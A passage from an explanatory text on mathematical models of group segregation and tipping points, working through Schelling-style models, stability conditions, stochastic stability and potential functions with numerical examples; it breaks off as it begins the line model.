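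Complete separation is possible at a lower *J*. If all the As choose one option and all the Bs choose the other, *D* is 1, and anybody who switched would lose *J* points. Nobody prefers the other option by more than 1 point, so separation is stable whenever *J* exceeds 1, whatever the group sizes. With 80 As and 20 Bs, both outcomes are stable for any *J* between 1 and 1.56.

At *J* = 1.4, for example, the system can settle with 40 As and 10 Bs in each option, or with the groups apart. The tipping point, the unstable equilibrium between these two states, has about 62 As and 5 Bs in one option and 18 As and 15 Bs in the other. Only a large shock would push the system that far. But if *J* rose above 1.56 for a few years and the groups separated, *J* would have to fall below 1, not just to 1.4, before they mixed again.

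### A fixed penalty for being outnumbered

Now suppose people lose *c* points if their group is in the minority where they are, and otherwise don't care about the mix. Tastes are still spread evenly from −1 to 1, and *c* is 0.4.

With equal groups, any disturbance puts the As in the majority in one option, say option 1, and in the minority in the other. All As who like option 2 better by less than 0.4 then choose option 1, which makes 70% of the group. Only the 30% of Bs who like option 1 better by more than 0.4 choose it. However small the disturbance, the mix settles at 70:30. Any positive penalty *c* makes the even mix unstable, but a penalty of 0.05 would lead to a split of only 52.5:47.5. Under this rule, the instability of 50:50 is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the groups will end up. Small changes don't upset the 70:30 mix, because they don't alter which group is in the majority.

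If the groups instead have 60 As and 40 Bs, the proportional outcome puts 30 As and 20 Bs at each option. The Bs are outnumbered at both, so they incur the penalty whichever they choose and decide by taste alone. A few extra arrivals don't change anyone's payoff, so the proportional outcome survives small shocks.

If six As leave option 1 and six Bs replace them, the Bs become the majority there, by 26 to 24. Then 70% of the Bs choose option 1 and 70% of the As choose option 2. That gives 18 As and 28 Bs in option 1, and 42 As and 12 Bs in option 2. This state sustains itself, as does its mirror image. These two separated equilibria exist because *c*, at 0.4, is large enough for the smaller group to hold a majority somewhere. With groups of 60 and 40, *c* has to exceed 0.2, the difference between the groups' shares of the population. With groups of 80 and 20, it has to exceed 0.6.

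In both rules, *J* in the stability condition is the slope of the payoff at the mix being tested. Under the fixed penalty, the slope is infinite at a share of one half and zero elsewhere. A more realistic penalty might fall steadily from 0.4 points at a share of 45% to nothing at 55%. Its slope over that range is 4, so equal groups still leave 50:50 and settle at 70:30. If the same 0.4 points were spread over the whole range from 0% to 100%, the slope would be 0.4 and the even mix would be stable. Knowing how much people dislike being a small minority is therefore not enough to predict whether an even mix will last. The Detroit answers showed no jump at one half, which favours a gradual penalty, at least for housing.

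### The same equation as conformity

The economists Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, combined logistic tastes with a wish to conform and showed that several equilibria exist once the social influence exceeds a threshold. In a single group whose members gain *J* points times the difference in popularity between the two options, the fraction choosing option 1 solves the equation above for logistic tastes.

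If two equal groups, the As and the Bs, each want to avoid the other, then counting each B as choosing the opposite option turns avoidance into conformity. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* points out that the logistic shape is not essential. Any fixed distribution of tastes with a single peak gives either one equilibrium or three, and when there are three, two are stable and one is unstable.

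*Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of groups, each of which may be drawn towards some groups and repelled by others. For each pair of groups, Volpe multiplies the strength of the influence by the density of nearly indifferent people in the influenced group, and arranges the results in a matrix. An equilibrium is stable if the largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1. For two groups that care about own-group share, the eigenvalues at the proportional outcome are 0 and *k*, so the test reduces to the condition derived earlier.

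An unstable equilibrium can exist without a stable one. This can happen if one group wants to be with another that wants to get away from it, and their preferences are strong enough. Volpe's main result, which concerns strong influences, is that this cannot happen if, roughly, no group is repelled by its own choices. With two groups, it is enough that each is drawn to its own members and that both groups seek each other out or both keep apart. Then, for almost all distributions of tastes, there is exactly one more stable equilibrium than unstable ones, so an unstable equilibrium implies at least two stable ones. For example, the case of 80 As and 20 Bs at *J* = 1.4 has three stable equilibria and two unstable ones.

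In Volpe's 2025 model, payoffs are proportional to the fraction of each group choosing an option, but own-group share is a ratio of such fractions. The proof in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026), a later version, instead sets a condition on how choices respond at every state, so it also covers ratios. The own-group rule meets this condition because the As' advantage in option 1 always rises with *x* and falls with *y*. So if the proportional outcome is unstable, the groups will end up at least partly separated.

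Volpe's results also bear on which mix is better. Suppose two groups avoid each other and both prefer option 1, perhaps because it is the better school. One stable equilibrium then has most As in option 1, and the other has most Bs there. On average, each group is better off in the equilibrium where most of its members are in option 1, so no single outcome is best for both. Volpe warns that such comparisons depend on why people care about others' choices, even when different reasons lead to the same behaviour. He also applied the model to Project STAR, a large experiment on class sizes, and found that boys and girls conformed more to their own gender than to the other. This supports separate influences for each group, but the finding concerns school achievement and is not direct evidence of how pupils would sort themselves between schools.

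### Two rooms and head counts

*A state equation for the Schelling's segregation model* (Shin, Sayama and Choi, 2014) studies two groups of equal size that move between two identical rooms. A room's appeal to a person depends only on head counts. Each member of the person's own group adds 1, and each member of the other group adds *b*, which is negative if the groups repel each other. In each step, people leave the less appealing room at a rate proportional to the difference in appeal.

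The equations have nine resting points. In two of them the groups are in different rooms, and in two everybody is in the same room. In a fifth, each room has half of each group, and in most cases the slightest disturbance upsets this even split. When the groups started close to it, they always separated if *b* was below −0.5 and almost always ended up together in one room if *b* was above 0.5. In between, either could happen, depending on the disturbance, so the groups sometimes separated even when they mildly attracted each other.

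Shin and colleagues conclude that a mixed system can tip into separation when the attraction between groups is less than half the attraction within them. This threshold of one half applies when the system starts near the even split. Groups that are already apart stay apart for any *b* below 1, because an A gets more from a room full of As than from a room full of Bs.

When payoffs depend on head counts and *b* is positive, everybody can end up in one room, because people gain from company of any kind and the rooms never fill up. That may suit websites, the setting of the platform game in *Tiebout sorting in online communities* (2021), an earlier version of Lynham and Neary's work. For colleges or neighbourhoods with limited space, the share-based model is a better guide.

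When people respond to head counts, movement can also continue endlessly. If the As are drawn to the Bs while the Bs are repelled by the As, the As keep following the Bs from room to room. This does not happen when people respond to own-group shares, because both groups then respond to the same number, *D*. A group that prefers the other's company has a negative *J*, which lowers *k* and makes the proportional outcome more stable. If the groups are equal in size and tastes are evenly spread, *J*<sub>A</sub> = 1.5 and *J*<sub>B</sub> = −0.8 give a *k* of only 0.35.

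### Two sectors of work

*Occupational segregation in a Roy model with composition preferences* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applies the two-option model to jobs, with differences in potential pay replacing differences in taste. In a Roy model, people differ in what they could earn in each of two sectors and choose the one that pays them more. The paper adds a dislike of being in a small minority. A worker whose group has share *s* of a sector loses *c*/*s* there, so a member of a 1% minority loses 50 times as much as a member of a 50% group.

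For one convenient distribution of pay differences, the result is very simple. Let *w* and *m* be the fractions of women and men in sector 1, and *w*₀ and *m*₀ the fractions that would choose it for the pay alone. When both groups work in both sectors,

*w* = *w*₀ − γ<sub>w</sub>(*m* − *w*) and *m* = *m*₀ + γ<sub>m</sub>(*m* − *w*)

where γ measures a group's dislike of being in a minority relative to the spread of its pay differences, adjusted for the sizes of the groups. If γ<sub>w</sub> + γ<sub>m</sub> is below 1 and *m*₀ is larger than *w*₀, there is only one equilibrium. With equally full sectors, the general condition gives the same threshold, since *k* works out at exactly γ<sub>w</sub> + γ<sub>m</sub> for any group sizes.

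Below the threshold, the dislike of being outnumbered magnifies differences in pay. Suppose that 40% of women and 60% of men would choose sector 1 if only pay mattered.

| γ of each group | Women in sector 1 | Men in sector 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that redistributing income can separate the groups further. A flat tax that is paid back equally to everyone shrinks pay differences without changing how much people dislike being outnumbered, so it raises γ. At γ = 0.2, a tax of 25% would move the split from 33% and 67% to about 29% and 71%, and a tax of 50% would separate the groups completely. (The paper's after-tax formula multiplies γ by the untaxed fraction of income where it should divide, but the conclusion stands.) As evidence, they show that women make up a larger share of science, technology,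 engineering and mathematics graduates in EU countries with more unequal incomes. They call their mechanism one possible explanation, and a correlation across a couple of dozen countries that differ in many other ways is weak evidence for it.

In other versions of the model, a group can be missing from a sector that suits it. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men would choose sector 1 for the pay alone, and that γ is 1 for women and 0.2 for men. If no women work in sector 1, the first to enter would face an almost entirely male workforce, so she stays out. This gives a stable equilibrium with 62.5% of the men and no women in sector 1. If γ for women falls just below 0.96, this equilibrium disappears. A few women enter, which makes the sector more attractive to other women, and the model moves to a state with all the women and 37.5% of the men in sector 1. A slight change in workplace culture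 could therefore reverse which group is over-represented.

Still more equilibria can be stable when fewer people have very large pay differences. One of Chen and colleagues' examples has 17 equilibria, seven of them stable, although γ is only 0.11 for each group. In six of the stable equilibria, at least one group is absent from a sector. In the seventh, both groups work in both sectors, in nearly the proportions that pay alone would produce. A temporary shortage of one group can therefore become permanent, even where the dislike of being outnumbered is modest.

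### When everybody prefers the same place

Schelling asked in 1971 what would happen in his one-place model if people who left had only one other place to go, which was open to both groups and which everybody liked less than the first.

He argued that the two groups will not share the less popular place. If its mix differs from that of the preferred place, the group that faces a worse mix there has two reasons to leave, the mix and the place itself. If the mixes are the same, both groups would rather be in the preferred place. So at most one group will remain in the less popular place.

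This can create a stable mix. For example, 100 As and 50 Bs with tolerances from 0 to 5 have no stable mix if both groups have a refuge. But if there is only one alternative and the least tolerant As occupy it, all 50 Bs stay in the preferred place because they have nowhere better to go, and As enter until there are about 89. There are then 1.8 As for every B, a ratio that about a third of the Bs would reject if they had a place of their own. The mix lasts only because those Bs lack an alternative, but an outside observer could easily mistake it for a sign of tolerance.

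The shared alternative can also destroy a stable mix. With 100 people in each group and the same tolerances, the preferred place used to hold 80 As and 80 Bs. The 20 As and 20 Bs outside would now share a place they like less, with the same one-to-one mix, so they would rather move in. Schelling concluded that only the segregated extremes remain stable, but the reasoning of the previous case suggests that a different mix can be stable too. All 100 Bs and about 72 As can share the preferred place if the remaining As live in the alternative, because any B who left would join a place full of As.

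Schelling added that if some members of each group prefer one place and some prefer the other, both places may have stable mixes. The model with *J* and *k* shows when they do.

### Two neighbourhoods and a correction

Haw and Hogan modelled two neighbourhoods, assuming that everyone who leaves one must enter the other and that people care only about the mix where they live. The stable mixes they found have a small and very tolerant minority, and they require more tolerance than a stable mix in a single neighbourhood. With straight-line tolerance schedules, the larger group's highest tolerance multiplied by the ratio of the larger group to the smaller must exceed 6, compared with 3 for a single neighbourhood.

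*Dynamical systems of self-organized segregation* shows that Haw and Hogan's equations do not match the assumptions. Suppose each group has 100 people with tolerances from 0 to 5, and neighbourhood 1 has 60 As and 50 Bs while neighbourhood 2 has 40 As and 50 Bs. By the schedule, the As in each neighbourhood would accept up to 120 Bs, and the Bs are content too. Nobody who looks only at their own neighbourhood has a reason to move. Yet under the equations, As move from neighbourhood 2 to neighbourhood 1, because the As' contentment in a neighbourhood is treated as attracting more As to it.

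The corrected equations move only people who are discontented where they are, so every state in which everybody is content is an equilibrium. For two equal groups with the same straight-line schedules in both neighbourhoods, such states form a region around the even split once the highest tolerance in each group exceeds 2. The paper calls this region a "sea of equilibria". These equilibria are neutral, so nothing pulls a system back to any particular mix. Only the two segregated equilibria attract the system. If neither group is tolerant enough for such a region, the only mixed equilibrium is unstable.

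A stable mix is possible again only if people can also live outside both neighbourhoods, for example elsewhere in the city. If everyone moving between the two neighbourhoods first passes through the rest of the city, each neighbourhood independently follows the one-place model, with the same conditions for a stable mix.

This differs from Schelling's finding that a mix can be stable when there is no third place, because the two models make different assumptions about why people move. Schelling's residents compare the two places and all prefer the same one, so even people who are content outside it move in when its mix suits them. In the corrected model, neither neighbourhood is better than the other, and people move only when their own exceeds their limit, without comparing the two. As a result, no flow of newcomers replaces those who leave, and nothing restores a mix after a disturbance.

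The model of tastes also has no third place, but its proportional outcome is stable whenever *k* is below 1. People who leave by chance return, because they still prefer their old option and the mix has hardly changed. So the claim that stable mixing requires somewhere else to go holds for people who ignore the other option, but not in general.

| Model | What people respond to | Is there a third place? | Which mixes last |
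|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and own-group share | Both options, and their own tastes | No | The proportional outcome if *k* is below 1, often partial mixes if it is above |
| Schelling's shared alternative | Both places, with one that everybody prefers | No | Some mixes in the preferred place |
| Shin and colleagues | Head counts in both rooms | No | Everybody in one room |
| Corrected two neighbourhoods | Only the place where they live | No | Mixes that drift, with nothing to restore them |
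| Corrected version with the rest of the city | Each neighbourhood's mix compared with their own limit | Yes | The same as in one place |

*Dynamical systems of self-organized segregation* recommends that future versions of the model let people consider the mix of both neighbourhoods. Haw and Hogan's original equations might then make sense, because people would move to whichever neighbourhood attracted them more. However, people who were content where they lived would also move.

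Another weakness of both versions is that they treat the residents of each neighbourhood as the most tolerant members of their group. If 50 of the 100 As live in each neighbourhood, this is possible only if the As who are most tolerant in one neighbourhood are the least tolerant in the other. This strong difference in tastes between the neighbourhoods is not made explicit in the equations. An analyst with two real options would do better to measure tastes directly, since *k* depends directly on the number of nearly indifferent people.

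## Working out which equilibrium is reached

A place with 100 As, 100 Bs and tolerances running from 0 to 5 can settle as all A, as all B or with 80 of each. All three states are stable, so which one a real place reaches depends on where it starts and how people move.

### Where the place starts

If both groups reconsider at the same rate, the starting ratio determines which equilibrium is reached. The unstable mixes in this example are at 21% and 79% A. A place that starts with 10 As and 50 Bs is 17% A, so it becomes all B. One that starts with 15 As and 50 Bs is 23% A, so it ends up with 80 As and 80 Bs.

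Suppose that a quarter of people reconsider in each round, starting from 15 As and 50 Bs. The number of As rises to 80. The number of Bs rises to a peak of 87 after ten rounds, then falls slowly to 80.

Dokumacı and Sandholm proved that every path follows this pattern, in which one group's number never reverses direction and the other's reverses at most once. To see why, suppose that the As are increasing and the Bs are decreasing. Before the Bs could start to increase, their number would have to stand still for a moment. But As are still arriving at that moment, and each arrival makes the place less attractive to Bs, so their number falls again. The As can't start to decrease either, because the fall in Bs makes the place more attractive to them. So once the two numbers move in opposite directions, they continue to do so. If both are rising or both are falling, one of them may reverse, and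 from then on they move in opposite directions. Each number eventually moves in only one direction within a fixed range, so it must settle, and every path therefore ends at an equilibrium.

A forecaster who sees As arriving while Bs leave can therefore expect the trend to continue, but not necessarily until the Bs have gone. In the example above, As arrive and Bs leave after round ten, but the trend stops at 80 and 80.

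The proof assumes that each group avoids the other. If one group follows another that avoids it, people can keep moving forever, as in the two-room model of Shin and colleagues.

### How fast each group reacts

If one group reacts faster than the other, the starting ratio alone no longer determines which equilibrium is reached. The earlier place with 100 As, 50 Bs and tolerances up to 2 went from ten of each to all A. From the same start, it becomes all B if half of the Bs but only a tenth of the As reconsider in each round. After three rounds there are 28 Bs and 17 As, and after six there are more than two Bs for every A, which no A accepts.

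Very fast reactions can also upset a mix that would otherwise be stable. Bischi and Merlone (2011), in *An Adaptive Dynamic Model of Segregation*, let everybody react once per round to the numbers of the round before. With 100 people in each group, the rule for the As is

new number of As = As × [1 + γ × (Bs they would accept − Bs present)/100]

and the Bs follow the same rule. The number cannot go below 0 or above 100. The speed γ measures how strongly people react. At γ = 1.2, a group shrinks by 12% in one round for every ten people by which the other group exceeds its limit.

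In one of their examples, tolerances go up to 3.3 among the As and 3.5 among the Bs. The mix of about 64 As and 76 Bs passes the slope test. The table shows what happens in a place that starts with nearly everybody inside, at a low speed and at the speed they used.

| Round | γ = 0.2: As, Bs | γ = 1.2: As, Bs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90, 95 | 90, 95 |
| 1 | 78, 81 | 19, 11 |
| 2 | 74, 77 | 29, 13 |
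| 3 | 72, 75 | 48, 15 |
| 4 | 71, 74 | 86, 15 |
| 5 | 70, 74 | 100, 8 |
| 6 | 69, 73 | 91, 1 |
| 7 | 69, 73 | 100, 0 |

At the low speed, the numbers gradually move towards the mix. At the high speed, most people in both groups leave at once. The Bs are slightly further over their limit, so more of them leave, and the few who remain are outnumbered when people start to come back. The As, who were slightly outnumbered at the start, end up as the only group there. From starting points closer to the mix, the numbers swing between about 69 As with 80 Bs and 61 As with 67 Bs. At still higher speeds, the swings become irregular.

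Bischi and Merlone think overshooting is natural when people decide impulsively or with little information. But it also requires many people to act at once on the same outdated count. That could happen when students enrol for courses on one day a year. In a housing market where a few households move each month, everybody can see what the last movers did, so the slow column is the better guide.

### Leaving without choosing where to go

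People who have a reason to leave may have little say in where they end up. Cao and Cortez (2026), in *Relocation without preference*, modelled a city in which some families move at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to the mix. Others leave because of the mix, and are more likely to go when their neighbourhood has more families of the other group. Either way, they move to an empty house picked at random from the whole city.

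If nobody moves for unrelated reasons, the result depends on the size of the neighbourhoods. When each has only two houses, no mixed neighbourhoods survive, because a mixed pair eventually breaks up, and a family next to its own group or an empty house has no reason to leave.

Large neighbourhoods keep whatever imbalance they started with. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 houses, with 500 A families, 300 B families and 200 houses empty, and that the fraction of each group leaving each year is a tenth of the other group's share of the houses. The Bs occupy 30% of the houses, so 3% of the As leave, which is 15 families. The As occupy 50%, so 5% of the Bs leave, which is also 15. Equal numbers of As and Bs leave every other neighbourhood too, so equal numbers are looking for a house, and equal numbers arrive on average. The As' lead therefore stays at about 200, however many families move.

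Moves made for reasons unrelated to a neighbourhood's mix gradually remove the lead. For groups of equal size, Cao and Cortez proved that any amount of such movement eventually gives every neighbourhood the same mix, and their simulations suggest the same for unequal groups. With equal groups, the lead shrinks at the same rate as families make these moves, no matter how much the groups dislike living together. If 10% of families a year move for unrelated reasons, the lead halves about every seven years.

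In this model, dislike that only drives people out doesn't tip a large neighbourhood. The tipping in the earlier models came from people leaving for places where their own group was larger, or refusing to enter places where it was smaller. The cancellation also requires both groups to be equally put off by each other. White and Black residents of Detroit differed in this, and the white respondents there were choosier about moving in than about staying. Real moves are therefore likely to separate people more than random ones do.

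### Leaving before the mix changes

So far, everybody has reacted to the present mix. Schelling pointed out that people may instead react to the mix they expect. His example was Russell Woods, a Detroit neighbourhood of about 700 single-family houses surrounded by racially mixed areas, which the researcher A. J. Mayer had watched change. Black families bought a few houses there in 1955, and the sale of the third convinced everybody that the neighbourhood would become mixed. A year later, Black families had bought 40 houses, and opinion was divided on whether the neighbourhood would become entirely Black. After another two years they owned more than half, and nobody doubted that it would.

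Three houses in 700 is 0.4%. In the 1976 survey, only 7% of white Detroiters said they would try to leave even if one household in 15 were Black. The third sale can't have made much difference to anyone's daily life, but it changed what people expected to happen next.

Schelling argued that people who expect the mix to change leave early only if leaving late carries a penalty, such as a lower price for the house or difficulty in getting out at all. Without a penalty, someone who will be content for another three years can stay for three years and then go. Suppose that living in the neighbourhood is worth $2,000 a year to a white owner until the mix passes her limit, and that she expects her house to have lost $5,000 in value by then. If she thinks the mix will pass her limit in three years, staying is worth $6,000, so she waits. If she thinks it will take two years, staying is worth only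 $4,000, so she sells now. Her sale may convince her neighbours that the change is closer than they thought, and some who were waiting will then sell too. A tenant who can leave at a month's notice has no such reason to hurry.

When residents act on expectations, tipping starts once enough people have arrived to make them believe the neighbourhood will change. This can take far fewer arrivals than if residents acted on their tolerances alone, and it can break down a mix that would have been stable if everybody had waited. Predicting it requires knowing what residents believe and what they stand to lose, which a tolerance schedule doesn't show.

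Russell Woods does not show how much of the change expectations caused. As Schelling noted, banks and estate agents that were reluctant to deal with Black buyers in all-white neighbourhoods might drop their objections once a few Black families had moved in. Demand blocked elsewhere would then concentrate in that neighbourhood, and residents who expected this would have been right.

### Why nobody goes first

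Sometimes people would prefer a different equilibrium but can't reach it by moving one at a time. For example, an all-A place with tolerances up to 5 moves to 80 As and 80 Bs only if at least 27 Bs enter together.

No B wants to be among the first to arrive. The most tolerant B accepts up to five As per B, but the first B to arrive would face 100 As and the tenth would face ten per B. Each of the first 19 would find a mix that no B accepts. All 27 could still end up content if they trusted one another to come.

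Schelling wrote that getting "over the hump" between two stable equilibria often takes a large disturbance or concerted action. Either group can overwhelm the other by acting together, but they can't both succeed. If nobody organises the shift, it can still happen by coincidence, when enough people at about the same time make a choice that is bad for them. To say how often this will happen, we have to count how many such choices it takes.

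### Two websites and three outcomes

Lynham and Neary's platform game, with 17 As, 13 Bs and two websites, one of which everybody thinks is better, is small enough to work out which equilibrium is reached. As before, an A gains 0.84 points for each other A on the same site if it is the better one, or 0.16 if it is the worse one. A B gains 0.95 or 0.05 for each other B. Everybody loses 0.45 for each member of the other group on the same site. One randomly chosen person at a time reconsiders and picks the site that gives them more points.

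There are exactly three equilibria:

| Who is where | An A gets | An A would get by switching | A B gets | A B would get by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody on the better site | 7.59 | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| As on the better site, Bs on the other | 13.44 | −5.85 | 0.60 | −7.65 |
| Bs on the better site, As on the other | 2.56 | −5.85 | 11.40 | −7.65 |

Everybody using the worse site is not an equilibrium, because each A would get −3.29 there and could get 0 by moving to the empty site. A group can't stay divided between the sites either. If the As on one site are content to stay, an A on the other site would do even better by joining them, because the site would then have one more A.

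The payoffs depend on head counts, so there is no single percentage at which a group leaves. The next table shows the smallest number of As who would stay on the better site for different numbers of Bs there.

| Bs on the better site | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest As who would stay | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| As' share of the site at that point | 25% | 38% | 42% | 41% | 43% |

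Lynham and Neary therefore replace the tipping point with a *tipping set* for each equilibrium. An equilibrium's basin is the set of states from which the system is certain to reach it, and its tipping set is the set of states in the basin that one person's switch could take out of it. For the equilibrium with everybody on the better site, the basin contains every state with at least ten As and at least ten Bs there. Its tipping set contains the states where one group has exactly ten members on the site and the other has ten or more.

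A starting point outside the three basins can lead to any of the three equilibria, depending on the order in which people happen to get their turns. For example, if five As and five Bs are on the better site, everybody on the other site would like to join them. If the As get their turns first, they fill the site and the Bs leave, and the reverse happens if the Bs get theirs first. If the two groups arrive at about the same pace, everybody stays.

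### Counting errors

*Stochastic stability*, a technique economists developed in the early 1990s, identifies the equilibria where a system spends almost all its time in the very long run if people very rarely make errors by choosing at random. A move between equilibria that takes four simultaneous errors happens far more often than one that takes nine. If each person errs 1% of the time, each additional error required makes a move roughly 100 times rarer.

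If everybody starts on the better site and four Bs leave by mistake, each of the other nine Bs gets 8 × 0.95 − 17 × 0.45 = −0.05 and would get 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 on the other site. If one of the nine is the next to reconsider, that person leaves, and the rest have even more reason to follow. If one of the four who left reconsiders first, that person goes back. Four is therefore the smallest number of errors that can separate the groups.

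Going the other way is harder. If the As are on the better site and the Bs on the other, a B who tries the better site alone gets −7.65. Nine Bs have to make this mistake before a tenth would come voluntarily, for 9 × 0.95 − 17 × 0.45 = 0.90 instead of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The same calculation for every pair of equilibria gives:

| From | To | Fewest errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody on the better site | As better, Bs worse | 4 | Four Bs leave |
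| Everybody on the better site | Bs better, As worse | 8 | Eight As leave |
| As better, Bs worse | Everybody on the better site | 9 | Nine Bs arrive |
| As better, Bs worse | Bs better, As worse | 10 | Eight As leave and two Bs arrive |
| Bs better, As worse | Everybody on the better site | 9 | Nine As arrive |
| Bs better, As worse | As better, Bs worse | 9 | Four Bs leave and five As arrive |

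The long-run outcome is the stochastically stable equilibrium, which is the one with the lowest error total. The total for each equilibrium is the sum of the errors needed for one exit from each of the other two. The exits must be chosen so that following them always leads to the equilibrium being assessed.

- **As on the better site, Bs on the worse one:** 4 errors from the mixed state and 9 from the mirror image, 13 in total.
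- **Bs on the better site, As on the worse one:** 4 errors from the mixed state to the As' favourite and 10 from there, 14 in total.
- **Everybody on the better site:** 9 errors from each of the others, 18 in total.

In the long run, the As have the better site to themselves. The mixed state is stable against any three errors, but it is so much easier to leave than to reach that the system hardly ever returns to it. The two separated states are much more closely matched, with a difference of one error.

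### A quantity that every voluntary move raises

Counting errors treats them all as equally likely, but people probably make an error less often when it would lower their payoff more, as Lynham and Neary assume. In their version, the chance of choosing a site follows the usual formula for choice experiments, with each payoff multiplied by β, so errors become rarer as β grows.

The long-run outcome can still be found because the game has a *potential function*, a single number for the whole system that changes, whenever one person moves, by exactly as much as the mover's own payoff. People therefore raise the number when they move voluntarily and lower it when they move in error. Without errors, they keep moving until no single move can raise the number, which is an equilibrium. With rare errors, the system spends almost all its time where the number is highest.

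In the platform game, the potential is a sum over pairs of people. Each pair of As adds 0.84 if both are on the better site and 0.16 if both are on the worse one, and each pair of Bs adds 0.95 or 0.05. Each pair of an A and a B adds 0.45 if they are on different sites. There are 136 pairs of As, 78 pairs of Bs and 221 mixed pairs, which gives

- **As better, Bs worse:** 136 × 0.84 + 78 × 0.05 + 221 × 0.45 = 217.59
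- **Bs better, As worse:** 136 × 0.16 + 78 × 0.95 + 221 × 0.45 = 195.31
- **Everybody on the better site:** 136 × 0.84 + 78 × 0.95 = 188.34

The equilibrium with the highest potential is also the one found by counting errors. The potential also gives the relative likelihood of these three states when errors are not very rare, because each state's long-run probability is proportional to exp(β × potential). At β = 0.2, the system is in the first state about 86 times as often as in the second and about 350 times as often as in the third.

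This result is sensitive to group size. With 15 Bs instead of 13, there are 105 pairs of Bs, and the Bs get the better site in the long run. A forecaster who miscounted a group by two people would predict the opposite outcome.

Whether the groups share a site in the long run also depends on how much they dislike each other. With 17 As and 13 Bs, everybody using the better site is an equilibrium as long as each member of the other group lowers a user's payoff by no more than 0.67 points. It is the long-run outcome only if the reduction is no more than about 0.32 points. Between those figures, a mixed site can last for a long time, but the theory predicts that the groups will eventually separate.

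*Dynamic models of residential segregation* (Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen, 2012) applies the same method to a city divided into blocks. At each step, a randomly chosen person considers a randomly chosen empty home and usually moves there if it is better. A potential function exists if, in any given mix, adding one B lowers each A's payoff by the same amount as adding one A lowers each B's. The platform game meets this condition because the loss is 0.45 for both groups.

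When there are empty homes, payoffs based on own-group share don't meet the condition for a potential, because the two groups affect each other unequally. In a block with 30 As and 10 Bs, one more B lowers the As' share by 1.8 points, but one more A lowers the Bs' share by only 0.6. If there are hardly any empty homes, however, a potential exists for any preferences, even when the two groups want different things, as they did in Detroit. In a full block, the number of As also determines the number of Bs, so a person's payoff depends only on the size of their own group. The condition is much stricter if people count only their nearest neighbours. Where no potential exists, counting errors still works, but it takes more work.

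The potential can also be used to compare what people want with what they get. Suppose two nearly full blocks of 100 homes each together house 100 As and 100 Bs, who follow the peaked rule from the section on preferences. Everybody gets 10 points in an evenly mixed block and 6 in a block of their own group. The potential is the sum of the payoffs that people get on arrival if they move in one by one, where *s* is their group's share of all 100 homes in the block.

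1. In a mixed block, the payoffs of the 50 As climb from 0 to 10 as they arrive. The average is 5, so they add 250. The 50 Bs add another 250, which makes 500.
2. In an all-A block, the first 50 As also add 250. The payoffs of the next 50 fall from 10 to 6, with an average of 8, so they add 400. That makes 650.
3. Two mixed blocks therefore have a potential of 1,000, and two separate blocks have 1,300.

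In the long run the groups separate, although everybody would be better off in the mixed blocks. Grauwin and colleagues proved that this happens for peaked preferences of this kind whenever people even slightly prefer a block full of their own group to being in a tiny minority. They got the same result for people who are content whenever their own group makes up more than half of the block. The long-run state also gives people the highest total payoff only when each neighbour changes a person's payoff by a fixed amount.

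The reason, as with the newcomers who upset a contented mix, is that movers ignore their effect on their neighbours.

### How long the long run takes

The main objection to stochastic stability is that the long run may be far too long to matter. Suppose that everybody in the platform game reconsiders once a week and picks the wrong site 1% of the time. The chance that at least four of the 13 Bs are on the wrong site in a given week is about seven in a million. On this rough count, the mixed site could break up about once in 3,000 years. If people err 5% of the time, the chance rises to three in a thousand, and the wait falls to about six years.

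In larger groups, mistakes are very unlikely to move the group from one equilibrium to another. With 170 As, 130 Bs and the same payoffs, 47 Bs would have to leave by mistake at about the same time. Even at an error rate of 5%, the chance of this in a given week is less than one in 10²⁷. A website with thousands of users would stay in the first equilibrium it reached, which would depend on the starting point and the order in which users arrived.

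The long run can come quickly when people respond only to a small part of the system. In simulations by Grauwin and colleagues, a city of 900 homes in blocks of 25 reached its long-run pattern before people had averaged 25 chances to move each. The number of errors needed to upset a block depends on the size of the block, so a large city needn't take longer to get there than a small one.

But these simulations began with people scattered at random. They show that a city can reach its long-run state quickly from that start, which is easier than first having to leave a stable mix. Even in a small block, a stable mix with a large basin of attraction can still outlast everybody who lives in it.

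Errors are also not always independent. When a website goes down for a day or a large employer moves away, many people change their behaviour at once, and a mix that would take 47 separate mistakes to tip may tip after one such event. A forecaster can therefore learn more about a large group from a list of events that could move many people together than from the error rate of individuals.

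## When people count only their nearest neighbours

Everybody in a club or college responds to the same mix, but householders may care only about the homes next to theirs. Each householder then responds to the mix in their own neighbourhood, which overlaps with other people's. Schelling studied this case with models of people arranged along a line and on a checkerboard.

### Outnumbered in an evenly mixed city

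If a coin toss decides which group lives in each home, the whole city will be close to 50:50, but many residents will be outnumbered by their neighbours. The chance that three or fewer of a resident's eight neighbours are from their own group is the same as the chance of three or fewer heads in eight tosses, which is 93 in 256, or 36%. In Schelling's random row of 35 As and 35 Bs, 26 people (37%) had fewer than four neighbours from their own group among their nearest eight.

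Neighbourhood size matters most when people require only a small share of their neighbours to be from their own group. The table gives the percentage of residents in a random 50:50 city who have less than their required share.

| Minimum own-group share | 8 neighbours | 24 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| One half | 36% | 42% |

Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, found that the spread of local shares in a random city is inversely proportional to the radius within which people count. If people want at least a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, counting over a wider area therefore leaves few of them discontented. If they want at least half, a wider area doesn't reduce discontent, because an exact tie, which they accept, is rarer among 24 neighbours than among eight.

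A regular pattern can put everybody in the minority. If men and women alternate around a dinner table, each person is outnumbered two to one in the group of three they form with their immediate neighbours. Schelling points out that if each person also counts the next person on either side, they are in a three-fifths majority.

Everyone can also be in a local majority, which is impossible when two groups share one club. In a long row of alternating blocks of five As and five Bs, four of each person's eight nearest neighbours are from their own group, so each person is in a majority of five to four after counting themselves.

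### The line

Schelling's line follows these rules:

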